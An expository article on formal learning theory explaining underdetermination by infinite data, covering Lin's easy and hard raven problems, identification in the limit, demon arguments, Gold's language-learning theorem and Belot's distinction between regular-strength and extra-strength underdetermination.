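# Underdetermination by infinite data: when different hypotheses produce the same data stream

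## Questions, data streams and what it means to learn the truth

Underdetermination by infinite data arises when two hypotheses disagree about the world but fit exactly the same observations, however long anyone looks. Suppose two people each watch an endless series of ravens to find out whether all ravens are black, and both see only black ones. All ravens are black in one person's world, but the other's contains a white raven that is always out of sight. Since the two see the same things forever, any rule for drawing conclusions from observations will give them the same answer at every moment, and at most one of them can be right. More watching cannot help them, whereas it can help when the problem is generalising from a small sample.

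### The parts of an inquiry

Formal learning theory, a field shared by philosophers, logicians and computer scientists, provides the vocabulary for stating this precisely. Its researchers ask whether any method of learning from data is guaranteed to reach the true answer to a given question. In *Unified Inductive Logic*, the philosopher Hanti Lin (2024) describes an inquiry by its hypotheses, the evidence that might come in, and the possibilities that the inquirer takes seriously. The hypotheses are rival answers to one question, and exactly one of them is true in any given world. The evidence forms a tree in which each node is a finite sequence of data, such as "black, black, white", and each further observation leads along one of the branches from that node.

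An infinite path through the tree is a *data stream*, the whole sequence of observations that the inquirer would receive if inquiry never stopped. Lin (2024) points out in *Convergence to the Truth* that the path on which every raven is black describes a world in which every raven observed would be black if observation continued indefinitely. It does not assume that anyone actually observes ravens forever.

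A *world* is then a pair, which Lin writes as

w = (e₁e₂e₃…, h)

where e₁, e₂, e₃ and so on are the successive observations and h is the hypothesis that is true in that world. (In Lin's general definition the place of h can hold anything else that bears on the question, such as the physical probabilities behind the data.) The inquirer's *background assumptions* are a set of such worlds, namely all those that the inquirer does not rule out at the start. A method has to succeed in every world in the set, and nobody asks how it would do elsewhere. Lin adds a measure of how far a guess lies from the truth, which matters for questions about quantities. For a yes-or-no question it does no more than mark right and wrong.

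An *inference method* is a function that takes any finite run of data and returns either one of the hypotheses or a question mark, which stands for suspended judgement. Schulte (2005), in *Logically Reliable Inductive Inference*, treats the method as a black box, so it can represent a scientist's habits of belief as well as an explicit procedure. It need not be computable. The only real restriction is that the method receives the data so far and never the h.

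One can do a good deal of learning theory without writing worlds as pairs. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Basic Formal Definitions*, Oliver Schulte counts a claim as an empirical hypothesis only if the complete data stream settles whether it is true, and for most purposes he identifies the hypothesis with the set of data streams on which it is correct. Under that convention the two birdwatchers have nothing to disagree about, because "All ravens are black" becomes "all observed ravens are black", which is true for both of them. Schulte acknowledges that some nonblack ravens might never be observed, but replies that the generalisation would at least get the observations right. That is a good goal for an inquirer, but it is different from finding out what colour ravens are, and one needs the pairs to state the difference.

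### The easy raven problem

The simplest case in which a method succeeds is what Lin calls the easy raven problem. The question is whether all ravens are black, and the possible answers are Yes and No. The inquirer observes ravens one at a time and writes 1 for a black raven and 0 for a nonblack one, so a data stream is an infinite string of ones and zeros.

Any stream with a 0 in it belongs with the answer No, because the counterexample is there in the record. The stream 111…, with no 0 anywhere, could in principle go with either answer. It goes with Yes if all ravens are black and with No if the exceptions never come into view. The background assumption of the easy problem removes exactly one world, (111…, No). In words, if there is a nonblack raven, the inquirer would sooner or later see one. (Lin's *hard* raven problem puts that world back in.)

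The next rule is "say Yes until a nonblack raven appears, and No from then on". Here are its answers for the start of two data streams, one in which every raven is black and one in which the fourth raven is white.

| Ravens seen | All ravens black: data | Answer | Fourth raven white: data | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Yes | 1 | Yes |
| 2 | 11 | Yes | 11 | Yes |
| 3 | 111 | Yes | 111 | Yes |
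| 4 | 1111 | Yes | 1110 | No |
| 5 | 11111 | Yes | 11101 | No |

When the fourth raven is white, the rule gives three false answers and then the true one from then on. The fifth raven is black, but this doesn't change the answer, since one exception makes the generalization false.

The same reasoning covers every admitted world. If the stream contains a 0, and the first one is at position k, the rule outputs No from stage k onward, and No is true. If the stream contains no 0, the rule outputs Yes at every stage, and Yes is true because the background assumption excludes (111…, No), the only world with that stream in which Yes is false. In that world the rule would be wrong at every stage.

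### One sample size for all worlds, or one for each

The rule succeeds, but the number of ravens it needs depends on the world. It needs none if every raven is black, four if the first white one comes fourth, and a million and one if the first white one comes after a million black ones. An inquirer might reasonably want to meet a stricter standard, with a number fixed in advance after which the answer is sure to be right. Lin distinguishes the two standards as follows.

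- *Uniform convergence*: there is a number n such that, in every admitted world, the method gives the true answer at stage n and at all later stages.
- *Pointwise convergence*: in every admitted world, there is a number n such that the method gives the true answer at stage n and at all later stages.

The definitions differ only in the order of "there is a number" and "in every admitted world". The order matters because, for example, the fact that everybody has a birthday doesn't imply that some day is everybody's birthday. Formal learning theorists call the pointwise standard *identification in the limit*. It requires that, in every admitted world, the method gives the true answer at some finite stage and keeps giving it from then on.

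No method achieves uniform convergence in the easy raven problem. Suppose a method is said to be right in every admitted world once it has seen 1,000 ravens. In one admitted world, all ravens are black. In another, the first 1,000 ravens are black and the next one is white. After 1,000 observations the method has received the same data in both worlds, so it returns the same output in both. Since the true answers differ, the method fails to give the true answer in at least one of them. The same argument applies to any other number of ravens.

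This pair of worlds resembles the birdwatchers' pair, except that the data agree for only 1,000 observations. They then differ, and the rule from the last section corrects its error at the next raven. No observation can lead to such a correction in the birdwatchers' case, because their data never differ.

Uniform convergence is possible for some questions. Ten observations are enough to answer "Is the tenth raven black?" in every world. Stronger background assumptions can also make uniform convergence possible. If the inquirer could assume that a nonblack raven, if there is one, would appear among the first 1,000, then 1,000 observations would settle whether all ravens are black. What an inquirer can learn therefore depends as much on the set of worlds the assumptions allow as on the question.

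A question has *strong learnability* if, given the background assumptions, some method achieves identification in the limit on it. One successful method is enough to establish this, while showing that a question lacks strong learnability requires showing that every possible method fails in at least one case the assumptions allow. The easy raven problem has strong learnability because the rule above succeeds on it.

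### Success without certainty

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002), Schulte compares the bold rule with a sceptical one, which says No once a nonblack raven appears and otherwise suspends judgement. The sceptical rule never makes a mistake, but if all ravens are black it never answers the question, and so does not identify the answer in the limit. A method that succeeds in every admitted world must risk error, because if all ravens are black it has to say Yes at some finite stage, when the data are still compatible with a white raven appearing later.

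So the method can reach the truth without its user knowing that it has. If a nonblack raven turns up, the inquirer can be certain that the answer is No and that the method will not change its answer again. If none turns up, the inquirer can never be certain that the answer is Yes, because the next raven could always be nonblack. Schulte calls "all ravens are black" refutable but not verifiable, meaning that a finite run of data can prove it false but never prove it true.

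The philosopher Hilary Putnam (1965), in *Trial and error predicates and the solution to a problem of Mostowski*, described the same situation for computing machines. An ordinary decision procedure prints its answer and stops. Putnam let the machine change its answer any finite number of times. The last answer must be correct, but nobody needs to be able to tell which answer is the last. If we always trust the latest answer, we make finitely many mistakes and then get it right, yet "we are never sure that we have the correct answer".

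It is easy to confuse knowing that a rule will settle on the truth with knowing that it has already done so. Someone who has followed the proof for the easy raven problem knows, before seeing any ravens, that the rule will settle on the truth in any world the assumptions allow. But even after a long run of black ravens, this person cannot know that the rule has already settled.

A question can be strongly learnable even if neither answer can ever be established with certainty. In Schulte's example, either all but finitely many swans are white or all but finitely many are black. No finite run of data refutes either hypothesis, since any swans of the other colour might be exceptions. An inquirer who keeps a first guess until the data contradict it will therefore never change it, even if it is wrong. Schulte's rule is to start with either answer and switch whenever more than 70 percent of the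 swans observed so far have the other colour. Eventually the exceptions run out, the share of swans with the majority colour rises above 70 percent and stays there, and the inquirer stops switching, though without proof that the answer is correct.

### Convergence as a standard

The idea predates its mathematical treatment. Charles Sanders Peirce, the American pragmatist, imagined a Greek who has watched the tide rise every half-day and provisionally accepts that it always will. According to a passage that Lin quotes, the Greek is justified because anyone who keeps to the same method must eventually correct any mistakes it causes. Hans Reichenbach applied this idea to estimating probabilities, and Schulte credits Reichenbach's student Putnam with making it a general framework for inductive inference. E. Mark Gold independently reached the same idea in a 1967 study of how a learner could identify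 a language from examples of its sentences. In *Convergence to the Truth and Nothing but the Truth*, Kelly and Glymour then used learning theory to work out when inquiry can eventually answer a clear question. Kevin Kelly's book *The Logic of Reliable Inquiry* (1996) became the main source for later treatments.

Rudolf Carnap objected to Reichenbach in 1945 that a standard concerned only with the long run gives no guidance on what to believe now. A method could output No after each of the first million black ravens, give sensible answers afterwards, and still identify the answer in the limit.

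Lin answers by requiring more than convergence to the truth when a problem allows it. Call a method stable if it never drops the true answer after outputting it. In the easy raven problem, the "say Yes until" rule is both stable and convergent, so an inquirer can demand both properties, which together rule out the perverse methods. Suppose a method outputs No after five black ravens. To converge to the truth in the world where all ravens are black, it must later switch to Yes, for example after eight. But in a world where the ninth raven is the first white one, No was true all along, so the method had the true answer after five ravens and dropped it by the eighth. A stable and convergent method therefore cannot output No when every raven so far has been black, even at the beginning.

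This reply may or may not carry over to harder problems, and Carnap was right that identification in the limit is a lenient standard on its own. It lets a method take arbitrarily long to converge, make any finite number of mistakes and never signal that it has finished. This leniency is an advantage when showing that a question is out of reach. If no method can meet even this standard on a question, none can achieve uniform or stable convergence on it either. An inquirer who keeps the question and the background assumptions must then settle for something weaker, such as the high probability of being right that statisticians ask for.

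## Why no method can separate two worlds with the same data stream

The easy raven problem is solvable because its background assumptions exclude one world, in which the inquirer sees only black ravens even though some raven is not black. An inquirer may have no good reason to exclude that world. If it is included, no inference method achieves identification in the limit.

### The hard raven problem

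Lin (2022), in *Modes of Convergence to the Truth*, sets out the *hard raven problem*, in which the inquirer takes for granted only that ravens do not change colour over time. The question is still whether all ravens are black. The admitted worlds are now of three kinds:

- All ravens are black, so the inquirer never sees a nonblack one, and the answer is Yes.
- Some raven is nonblack and the inquirer would sooner or later see one, so the answer is No.
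- Some raven is nonblack but the inquirer would never see one, however long the search went on. The answer is again No.

Lin calls worlds of the last kind Cartesian scenarios of induction, after Descartes's deceiving demon. In Lin's example, a demon always hides a white raven behind the inquirer. A white raven on an island that nobody visits would have the same effect.

If the inquirer observes only ravens, as in the easy problem, the only Cartesian data stream is 111…, which is now compatible with both answers. Lin's inquirer also observes things that are not ravens and records them with a third symbol. This allows infinitely many streams without a nonblack raven, one for each order in which black ravens and other things might appear, and all are compatible with both answers. The same argument applies to each, so 111… is enough to illustrate it.

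Two worlds are *empirically equivalent* if they have the same data stream, so equivalence depends on what a particular inquirer would record. Lin points out that the philosopher Bas van Fraassen uses the phrase differently. For van Fraassen, two theories are empirically equivalent if their claims about observable things are true in exactly the same worlds. A white raven behind someone's back is observable, since the person could turn around. So "all ravens are black" and its denial are not equivalent in van Fraassen's sense, even though the inquirer in the hard raven problem might receive the same data whichever is true.

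When two admitted worlds are empirically equivalent but have different true answers, even the whole data stream does not determine which answer is true. Kelly calls this *global underdetermination* in *The Logic of Reliable Inquiry*. Under *local underdetermination*, the whole stream would determine the answer, but every finite run of data leaves it open. An inquirer in the easy raven problem is in this position as long as only black ravens appear.

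Both kinds depend on the available evidence as well as on the theories. Kelly (1989), in *Formal Learning Theory and the Philosophy of Science*, had already asked which theories an inquirer can reliably distinguish on a given kind of evidence, and how background knowledge affects the answer. An inquirer who starts looking in new places gets a different data stream, which may change which theories they can distinguish.

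### The proof

Let w₁ be the world (111…, Yes) and w₂ the world (111…, No). No inference method achieves identification in the limit on a set of worlds that contains both.

1. Take any inference method M.
2. After n observations, M has the same input in w₁ as in w₂, namely a run of n ones.
3. M is a function, so it returns the same output in both worlds. Call this output aₙ.
4. This holds for every n, so the whole sequence of outputs a₁, a₂, a₃, … is the same in both worlds.
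5. Suppose that M identifies the answer in w₁. Then there is a stage k such that aₙ is Yes for every n from k onward.
6. By line 4, M also outputs Yes from stage k onward in w₂. The true answer there is No, so M does not identify it.
7. M therefore fails in w₁ or in w₂. Since M could be any method, every method fails in at least one of them.

Lin summarizes this by saying that a method converges to the truth in one of the worlds if and only if it fails to do so in the other. This is slightly too strong, because a method that always suspends judgement fails in both. The proof needs only one direction, that success in one world implies failure in the other.

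The failure is also worse than slow convergence, because at any stage M's output is true in at most one of the two worlds. Over the first n observations, M's true outputs in w₁ and w₂ therefore total at most n. The rule "say Yes until a nonblack raven appears" gets all n right in w₁ and none right in w₂. Another method can do better in w₂, but each true answer it gives there is false in w₁.

The proof applies to any question, about ravens or anything else, that has different true answers in two admitted worlds with the same data stream.

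### Cleverer methods, coin tosses and lower standards

More computing power does not help separate the two worlds. Line 1 allows M to be any function from finite runs of data to outputs, including functions that no computer could evaluate. A faster computer would compute aₙ sooner, but aₙ would still be the same in both worlds.

Glymour and Kelly base a related proof on Plato's *Meno*, where Meno asks how Socrates would recognise the answer to his question if he came upon it. In a chapter of Earman's *Inference, Explanation, and Other Frustrations* (1992), they prove that Socrates cannot acquire knowledge "no matter what powers we imagine Socrates to have", provided that knowledge requires him to announce a true general definition and never to announce a false one. Whatever evidence he has when he announces a definition, he could have received the same evidence in a world where that definition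 is false.

Socrates can escape that argument. In Glymour and Kelly's set-up, every particular fact eventually appears in the evidence, so there is nothing like a permanently hidden raven. If Socrates no longer has to announce that he has found the truth, he can reach it in the limit. Removing that requirement doesn't help an inquirer in the hard raven problem, because the proof above doesn't assume it.

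Running several methods side by side does not separate the two worlds either. If one method always outputs Yes and another always outputs No, one of them is right from the start in each world, but the inquirer still has to decide which to believe. Any rule for deciding from the data is itself an inference method, so the proof applies to it too.

A method that tosses its own coins is a more serious test, because its output is no longer a function of the data alone. Let p be the chance that such a method eventually settles on Yes when it receives 111…, and let q be the chance that it settles on No. It cannot settle on both, so

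p + q ≤ 1.

The method receives the same data in w₁ and w₂, and its coin tosses have the same probabilities in both. So p is its chance of success in w₁, q is its chance of success in w₂, and the smaller of the two is at most one half. An inquirer can get a one-half chance of success in both worlds by tossing a fair coin before looking at any ravens and sticking to the result. No method that studies the ravens can guarantee a higher chance in both worlds. If three worlds share a data stream and have three different answers, the bound drops to one third.

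This reasoning assumes the coins have no connection with the unseen raven. If they landed heads more often when a white raven existed, the tosses would be evidence about ravens and would belong with the rest of the data.

Statisticians often don't require a method to settle, only that its chance of giving the true answer at stage n approach one as n grows. A method that tosses coins cannot meet this weaker requirement either. At every stage, its chance of outputting Yes is the same in w₁ and w₂, and so is its chance of outputting No. These two chances add up to at most one, so they cannot both approach one.

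One can also drop the requirement that the method settle on an answer. Lin considers *partial identification in the limit*, which requires a method to output the true hypothesis infinitely often and each false hypothesis at most finitely often. A method can then suspend judgement infinitely often, for example by outputting Yes, ?, Yes, ? forever in a world where the answer is Yes. If there are infinitely many hypotheses, it can also make infinitely many errors, as long as it repeats no single error infinitely often.

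No method can solve the hard raven problem under this standard either. By line 4, a method produces the same sequence of outputs in both worlds. To succeed in w₁ it must output Yes infinitely often, and to succeed in w₂ it must output Yes only finitely often, so it cannot succeed in both.

The proof rules out every standard of success except those that a single sequence of outputs can meet in both worlds. One such standard requires the method to output the true answer infinitely often but places no limit on false answers. A method that alternates between Yes and No forever meets this standard without using the data, but its outputs don't help the user decide what to believe. Lin looks for a more useful standard by allowing failure in a negligible set of worlds.

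### When the data stream fixes the answer

The proof yields a condition that every question with strong learnability must meet: any two admitted worlds with the same data stream must have the same true answer. Put another way, the true answer must be a function of the data stream. There has to be a function f such that

h = f(e₁e₂e₃…)

in every admitted world (e₁e₂e₃…, h). Any successful method supplies such a function. In each admitted world the true answer is whatever the method's outputs settle on, and those outputs depend only on the data stream.

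In the easy raven problem, f gives Yes for 111… and No for every stream with a 0 in it. The hard problem includes both (111…, Yes) and (111…, No), so f would have to give both answers for 111…, which no function can do. Removing either world would make such a function possible. Removing (111…, No) gives the easy problem. If (111…, Yes) is removed instead, the answer is No in every remaining world, so a method that always outputs No succeeds. The observations give no reason to remove one world rather than the other.

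Schulte identifies a hypothesis with the data streams on which it is correct, which satisfies the condition by definition. Schulte and Juhl (1996), in *Epistemology, Reliable Inquiry and Topology*, apply this convention to "all swans are white" and state in a footnote their assumption that any nonwhite swan will eventually enter the scientist's data. The easy raven problem rests on the same assumption about ravens.

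The condition is also sufficient when the background assumptions admit only countably many data streams. One can then list the streams as s₁, s₂, s₃, …, with each at a finite position. The method finds the first stream on the list that the data have not yet refuted and gives the answer that goes with it. Belot calls this *learning by enumeration* in *Mechanical Turkeys*.

To see why the method works, suppose the actual stream is s₇. Each of the six streams before it on the list differs from s₇ at some position. Once the inquirer has passed the last of these positions, the data have refuted all six. No data will ever refute s₇, so from then on the method outputs f(s₇), the true answer. The same reasoning holds wherever the actual stream is on the list, because only finitely many others come before it.

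Nelson Goodman's puzzle about emeralds, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats as a learning problem, is an example. Suppose that either every emerald the inquirer examines is green, or every one is blue from some point on. The inquirer wants to know which stream is the actual one. Using G for green and B for blue, the inquirer happens to list the possibilities in the order BBBB…, GBBB…, GGGG…, GGBB…, GGGB… and so on, where the last letter of each repeats forever.

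| Emeralds examined | All green: data | First stream not refuted | Blue from the fourth on: data | First stream not refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | G | GBBB… | G | GBBB… |
| 2 | GG | GGGG… | GG | GGGG… |
| 3 | GGG | GGGG… | GGG | GGGG… |
| 4 | GGGG | GGGG… | GGGB | GGGB… |
| 5 | GGGGG | GGGG… | GGGBB | GGGB… |

The order of the streams affects how long the method takes but not whether it succeeds, provided that each stream has a finite position. The encyclopedia also describes a "gruesome" rule, which always predicts that the emeralds are about to turn blue. An inquirer who follows it in effect tries infinitely many colour-changing streams before the all-green one, and so never reaches the truth if all the emeralds are green.

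All this assumes that the list is available. A computer would have to generate it, and Belot explains why this is sometimes impossible. There are only countably many programs, so there are only countably many computable streams of ones and zeros, yet no program can list them all. Given such a list, one could compute a new stream by reversing the first entry of the first stream, the second entry of the second, and so on. The new stream would differ from every stream on the list, so the list would be incomplete. Computable learners can also accomplish some tasks that no computable learner can accomplish by enumeration. These limits are separate from underdetermination, since they apply to computers even when every admitted stream fixes the true answer.

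Learning by enumeration cannot be used when there are too many admitted streams to list, as there are even in the easy raven problem. Another method succeeds on that problem, but for some questions no method succeeds, even though no two worlds with different answers share a stream.

### Learning from pairs of items that differ

In Gold's framework, a learner tries to identify an unknown set, such as the set of sentences in a language. Gold showed that any countable collection of candidate sets is learnable if the learner eventually sees every item, labeled as in the set or not. The learner can use enumeration, listing candidate sets instead of streams. Every false candidate differs from the true set on at least one item, and the learner eventually sees that item.

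Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit*, study learners that receive less information than this. In each round the learner sees two items, exactly one of which belongs to the target set, but is not told which one. People collect such data when individual labels are too sensitive or costly to obtain.

Suppose that the target is either the set of even numbers or the set of odd numbers. The stream {0, 1}, {2, 3}, {4, 5}, … fits both, because each pair contains one even number and one odd number. Knowing that 0 belonged to the target would tell the learner which set it was, but no number of these pairs will. Li and colleagues state the general case for two infinite sets with no members in common. Matching each member of one set with a member of the other produces a stream that fits both targets, so any method must give the same outputs for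 both.

The even and odd numbers share some streams but not all. Li and colleagues require every member of the target to appear in some pair, but nonmembers need not appear. The stream {0, 1}, {2, 1}, {4, 1}, … therefore fits the even numbers but not the odd numbers, because 3 never appears. Even so, a single shared stream means that no method can identify both sets, because the learner must succeed on every stream that fits the target.

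Li and colleagues argue that no set of guesses about which item in each pair belongs to the target can be right for both targets, since they share the same stream. Guessing therefore can't reliably supply the data for a method that learns from members alone.

A set and its complement are the most obvious case, but many other sets share a stream. Li and colleagues prove that two different sets share a stream unless one contains the other, or the two overlap and together include every item. This result excludes the empty set and the set of all items, which allow no pairs. For example, the multiples of 2 and the multiples of 3 share a stream. It could pair 2 with 3, 4 with 9 and 6 with 1, since each pair contains exactly one multiple of 2 and exactly one multiple of 3.

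When one set contains the other, the learner can tell them apart. Suppose the candidates are the even numbers alone and the even numbers together with 1. If 1 belongs to the target, it must appear in some pair, and its partner must be another odd number. If 1 does not belong, no pair contains two odd numbers. The learner can therefore answer "the even numbers alone" until such a pair appears, and give the other answer from then on. The easy raven problem has the same solution, with a nonblack raven in place of the pair of odd numbers.

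Errors in the data can make different hypotheses share a stream they otherwise would not. Suppose the target contains every natural number except one, and the learner sees a list that will eventually include all its members. Without errors, the learner can succeed by always guessing that the missing number is the smallest one not yet on the list. But if one entry may be a mistake, the list 0, 1, 2, 3, … fits every candidate, because whichever number is missing from the target, its appearance on the list could be the mistake. A randomized method's chances of settling on each of these infinitely many answers add up to at most 1, so for some targets its chance of success is arbitrarily close to zero.

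Li and colleagues show that a learner does better on this problem with pairs than with a list of members. Every correct pair contains the missing number, so the learner can find it by counting how many pairs lack each number, despite any finite number of errors. If the number of errors can grow without limit, however slowly, any two candidate sets can produce the same stream of pairs.

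## Other reasons why a question cannot be learned

If two admitted worlds share a data stream but have different true answers, no method succeeds in both. Even when no such pair exists, and the complete data would therefore always determine the answer, every method may still fail. The problem of induction, the most familiar worry about learning from experience, often doesn't make a question unlearnable.

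### Ordinary induction

The ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus, whom Schulte and Juhl quote, argued that induction cannot establish a universal claim. Someone who checks only some of the cases may miss a counterexample, and nobody can finish checking infinitely many. In David Hume's version, bread has nourished people every day so far, but no record of past days, however long, guarantees that it will do so tomorrow.

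Both arguments describe local underdetermination, which is compatible with strong learnability. In *Gravity and Grace*, Belot (2022) solves Hume's case the same way as the easy raven problem, which is to keep guessing that bread always nourishes until a day comes when it doesn't. This strategy doesn't bring certainty, so Hume can still ask what justifies eating tomorrow's loaf.

In both problems, any two worlds with different answers eventually produce different data, which worlds with a shared stream never do.

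### A question that a demon can keep open

Suppose the inquirer now asks, "Will I observe only finitely many nonblack ravens?" The background assumptions allow every sequence of black and nonblack ravens. The data stream fixes the answer, which is yes if nonblack ravens eventually stop appearing and no otherwise. Yet no inference method identifies the answer in the limit.

Schulte and Juhl prove this for a question about physics, namely whether there are only finitely many kinds of elementary particle. Their data are yearly reports of whether physicists have found a new one. The proof imagines a demon who knows how the method works and chooses the data to suit. Unlike the demon in Lin's hard raven problem, this one hides nothing. For ravens, its instructions are:

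1. Show nonblack ravens until the method outputs No.
2. Show black ravens until the method outputs Yes.
3. Go back to step 1.

The method fails in each of three possible cases. If it never outputs No during a run of nonblack ravens, the demon continues that run forever, so the true answer is No but the method doesn't settle on it. If it never outputs Yes during a run of black ravens, the demon continues that run forever, and the inquirer sees only finitely many nonblack ravens. The true answer is then Yes, but the method doesn't settle on it. If every run ends, the method switches between Yes and No forever.

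One rule is to answer No if at least half of the ravens so far are nonblack, and Yes otherwise. Writing 1 for black and 0 for nonblack, the demon shows 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 and continues to alternate. The rule produces No, No, Yes, No, Yes, No, Yes, and the answers never stop switching. The demon is only a way of describing this stream, which is among those the inquirer considers possible.

Different methods fail on different streams here, whereas in the hard raven problem every method fails in at least one of the same two worlds. For any two streams in the new question, some method succeeds on both. The same is true of any countable collection of streams, because the inquirer can learn by enumeration, so the demon can win only when uncountably many streams are admitted.

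Stronger background assumptions can therefore stop the demon without removing any hidden ravens. If the inquirer knew that either at most 1,000 ravens or infinitely many were nonblack, the rule "say Yes until the 1,001st nonblack raven" would succeed. The swan question, which assumes that either all but finitely many swans are white or all but finitely many are black, is learnable for a similar reason. A demon could keep Schulte's 70 percent rule switching only by showing infinitely many swans of each colour, and that assumption rules this out.

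A weaker standard of success also helps. *The Computable Testability of Theories Making Uncomputable Predictions* (Kelly and Schulte, 1995) defines *verification in the limit*, which requires a method to settle on Yes exactly when the hypothesis is true. If the hypothesis is false, the method may switch between answers forever. For example, a method that outputs Yes after every black raven and No after every nonblack one verifies "I will observe only finitely many nonblack ravens". It outputs Yes from the time the nonblack ravens stop, and keeps returning to No if they never do. The weaker standard doesn't help in the hard raven problem, where a method's outputs cannot settle on Yes in only one of the two worlds.

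Schulte and Juhl report a result by Juhl that the axioms of set theory determine whether there is a demon argument for every question that no method can answer. Under the axiom of choice and the continuum hypothesis, there is a hypothesis for which neither a successful method nor a demon argument exists. Under the axiom of determinacy, one of the two always exists.

### Which questions a method can settle

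Kelly's *The Logic of Reliable Inquiry* contains an exact test for yes-or-no questions whose answer the stream fixes. It treats a hypothesis as the set of admitted streams on which the hypothesis is true, and uses four terms from topology:

- A set of streams is *closed* if, whenever the actual stream is outside it, some finite run of data shows this. "At most three nonblack ravens" is closed, because a fourth would refute it.
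- A set is *open* if, whenever the actual stream is inside it, some finite run of data shows this. "At least four nonblack ravens" is open.
- A *countable union* of the sets S₁, S₂, S₃, … contains every stream that is in at least one of them.
- A *countable intersection* of those sets contains every stream that is in all of them.

A hypothesis is *decidable in the limit* if the question of whether it is true is strongly learnable. By Kelly's theorem, this holds exactly when the hypothesis is both a countable union of closed sets and a countable intersection of open sets.

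Schulte and Juhl state the second condition in a form that is easier to use. A hypothesis is a countable intersection of open sets exactly when its denial is a countable union of closed sets, because the streams outside an open set form a closed set.

To see why the two conditions are enough, suppose the hypothesis is the union of closed sets A₁, A₂, … and its denial is the union of closed sets B₁, B₂, …. The method is learning by enumeration, with sets in place of single streams. It finds the first set on the list A₁, B₁, A₂, B₂, … that the data have not refuted, and outputs Yes if it is an A set and No if it is a B set. The actual stream is in some set on the list, and because the sets are closed, the data eventually refute every set before the first one that contains the stream.

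The conditions are also necessary. Suppose a method M decides the hypothesis in the limit, and let Aₙ be the set of streams on which M outputs Yes at every stage from n onward. The hypothesis is the union of these sets, since M settles on Yes exactly when the hypothesis is true. Each Aₙ is closed, because if a stream is outside Aₙ, M outputs something other than Yes at some stage from n onward, and it gives the same output on every stream with the same data up to that stage. The same argument with No in place of Yes applies to the denial.

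"I will observe only finitely many nonblack ravens" meets the first condition because it is the union of "at most zero", "at most one", "at most two" and so on. It fails the second because its denial is not a countable union of closed sets. If it were, the method just described would decide the question, and the demon argument shows that no method can. In the swan problem, both answers are countable unions of closed sets, one built from limits on the number of black swans and the other from limits on the number of white swans.

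The result of the test can change with the background assumptions, because the admitted streams determine which sets count as open or closed. The test doesn't apply to the hard raven problem, where no set of streams corresponds to "all ravens are black".

### Learning a language from correct sentences

Gold's 1967 study of language learning showed that no learner can exactly learn a collection of languages that contains all finite languages and at least one infinite language over the same alphabet (summarised in Alves, 2021, *Language learnability in the limit for general metrics*). A language here is a set of sentences. The learner sees only sentences from the target language, in any order and possibly with repeats, and every sentence in that language appears at least once.

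The proof is easier to follow with numbers in place of sentences. Let the candidates be every finite set of natural numbers, together with the set of all natural numbers. An adversary repeats 0 until the learner guesses {0}, then 1 until it guesses {0, 1}, then 2 until it guesses {0, 1, 2}, and so on. If the learner fails to make one of these guesses, the adversary repeats the same number forever, and the target is a finite set that the learner does not settle on. If the learner makes every guess, the target is the set of all natural numbers, but the learner does not settle on it because it guesses a finite set infinitely many times.

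A complete list for a language contains exactly the items in that language, so no two candidate languages share a complete list. The problem is that every finite list, such as 0, 1, 2, fits both a finite set and the set of all natural numbers. A learner who could identify the target language could also say whether new numbers will ever stop appearing, which is much the same question as whether physicists will ever stop finding new particles.

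Johnson (2004), in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*, proves a more general version that covers any endless chain of growing languages together with the language that combines them all. Johnson also corrects writers who attribute the failure to the complexity of individual languages. Any single language is trivially learnable by a learner who always guesses it, and an infinite collection is learnable if no two of its languages share a sentence. The finite sets are also learnable without the infinite one, since the learner can guess exactly the numbers seen so far.

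The philosopher Jesse Prinz suggested that children could treat the absence of an expected sentence as evidence that it is ungrammatical. Johnson replies that Gold's theorem already covers learners who do this, because they still base their guesses on a finite list of correct sentences. But Johnson doubts that the theorem reveals much about children, because they need to learn only in normal surroundings, while the theorem requires success on every possible list, however strange.

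Dana Angluin worked out in 1980 which collections are learnable from such lists. Leaving computability aside, a countable collection is learnable exactly when each of its languages has a finite sample that is not contained in any candidate that is a proper subset of that language. The set of all natural numbers has no such sample here, because every finite sample is itself a candidate.

The learner can succeed with the labelled data that Gold also studied. It can, for example, guess the set of all natural numbers until some number is labelled a nonmember, and from then on guess the set of members seen so far.

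Weaker standards can also help, and *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* (2025) examines how far they avoid Gold's negative results. In the number example, letting the learner make two guesses at a time is enough. One guess is always the set of all natural numbers and the other is the set of numbers seen so far, so from some stage on one of the two is right.

Another option is to give the learner an easier task. Kleinberg and Mullainathan showed that, for any countable list of infinite languages, some learner can eventually produce new sentences of the target language without error. Suppose that the target contains every even number, and either the odd numbers up to some limit or all of them. No learner can identify it, by Johnson's version of the theorem, but a learner can always name an even number that hasn't appeared yet, without ever finding out where the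 odd numbers stop. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) builds on this result and proves that, for a broad class of algorithms, learning to produce all the unseen members and nothing else is impossible whenever the collection is not identifiable.

### When the obstacle is computation

Kelly and Schulte ask what changes if the inquirer's method must be a computer program. Suppose each observation is a 0 or a 1, and a theory predicts one sequence that no program can compute. An ideal method can test the theory by comparing each observation with the prediction and rejecting the theory at the first mismatch. But no program can decide in the limit whether the theory is true. Kelly and Schulte prove that if a program could even verify the theory in the limit, the theory's predictions would be computable.

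The result is different if each observation can be any natural number. Kelly and Schulte show that a program can then refute some theories with certainty even though no program can derive their predictions. For example, a theory might predict a list of which sentences of arithmetic are true. Where a true sentence says that a number of some kind exists, the list also gives the smallest such number. No program can produce this list, but a program can check its entries against each other, and any error eventually leads to a contradiction.

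### Regular-strength and extra-strength underdetermination

Belot distinguishes two kinds of underdetermination in which every finite data set is consistent with several of the hypotheses. A problem has *regular-strength underdetermination* if some method is guaranteed to converge to the truth as the data grow, and *extra-strength underdetermination* if no method has that guarantee. Where chance produces the data, a guarantee means convergence with probability one.

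Hume's problem about bread and the problem of finding a coin's bias from its tosses are both regular-strength. Finding both the bias and the nationality of the coin is extra-strength, because a French coin and a Canadian coin with the same bias give every sequence of tosses the same probability. Belot's other extra-strength example is identifying a continuous function from its values at positive numbers alone. Two continuous functions can agree at every positive number and differ at negative ones.

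In both of these extra-strength examples, different hypotheses fit the data equally well however much comes in, but Belot's definition doesn't require this. The question about finitely many nonblack ravens and Gold's problem are also extra-strength, although in both the complete data determine the answer. Belot also gives the example of whether a coin's bias is a rational number. Extra-strength underdetermination is therefore wider than Kelly's global underdetermination, and the ravens question is only local in Kelly's terms.

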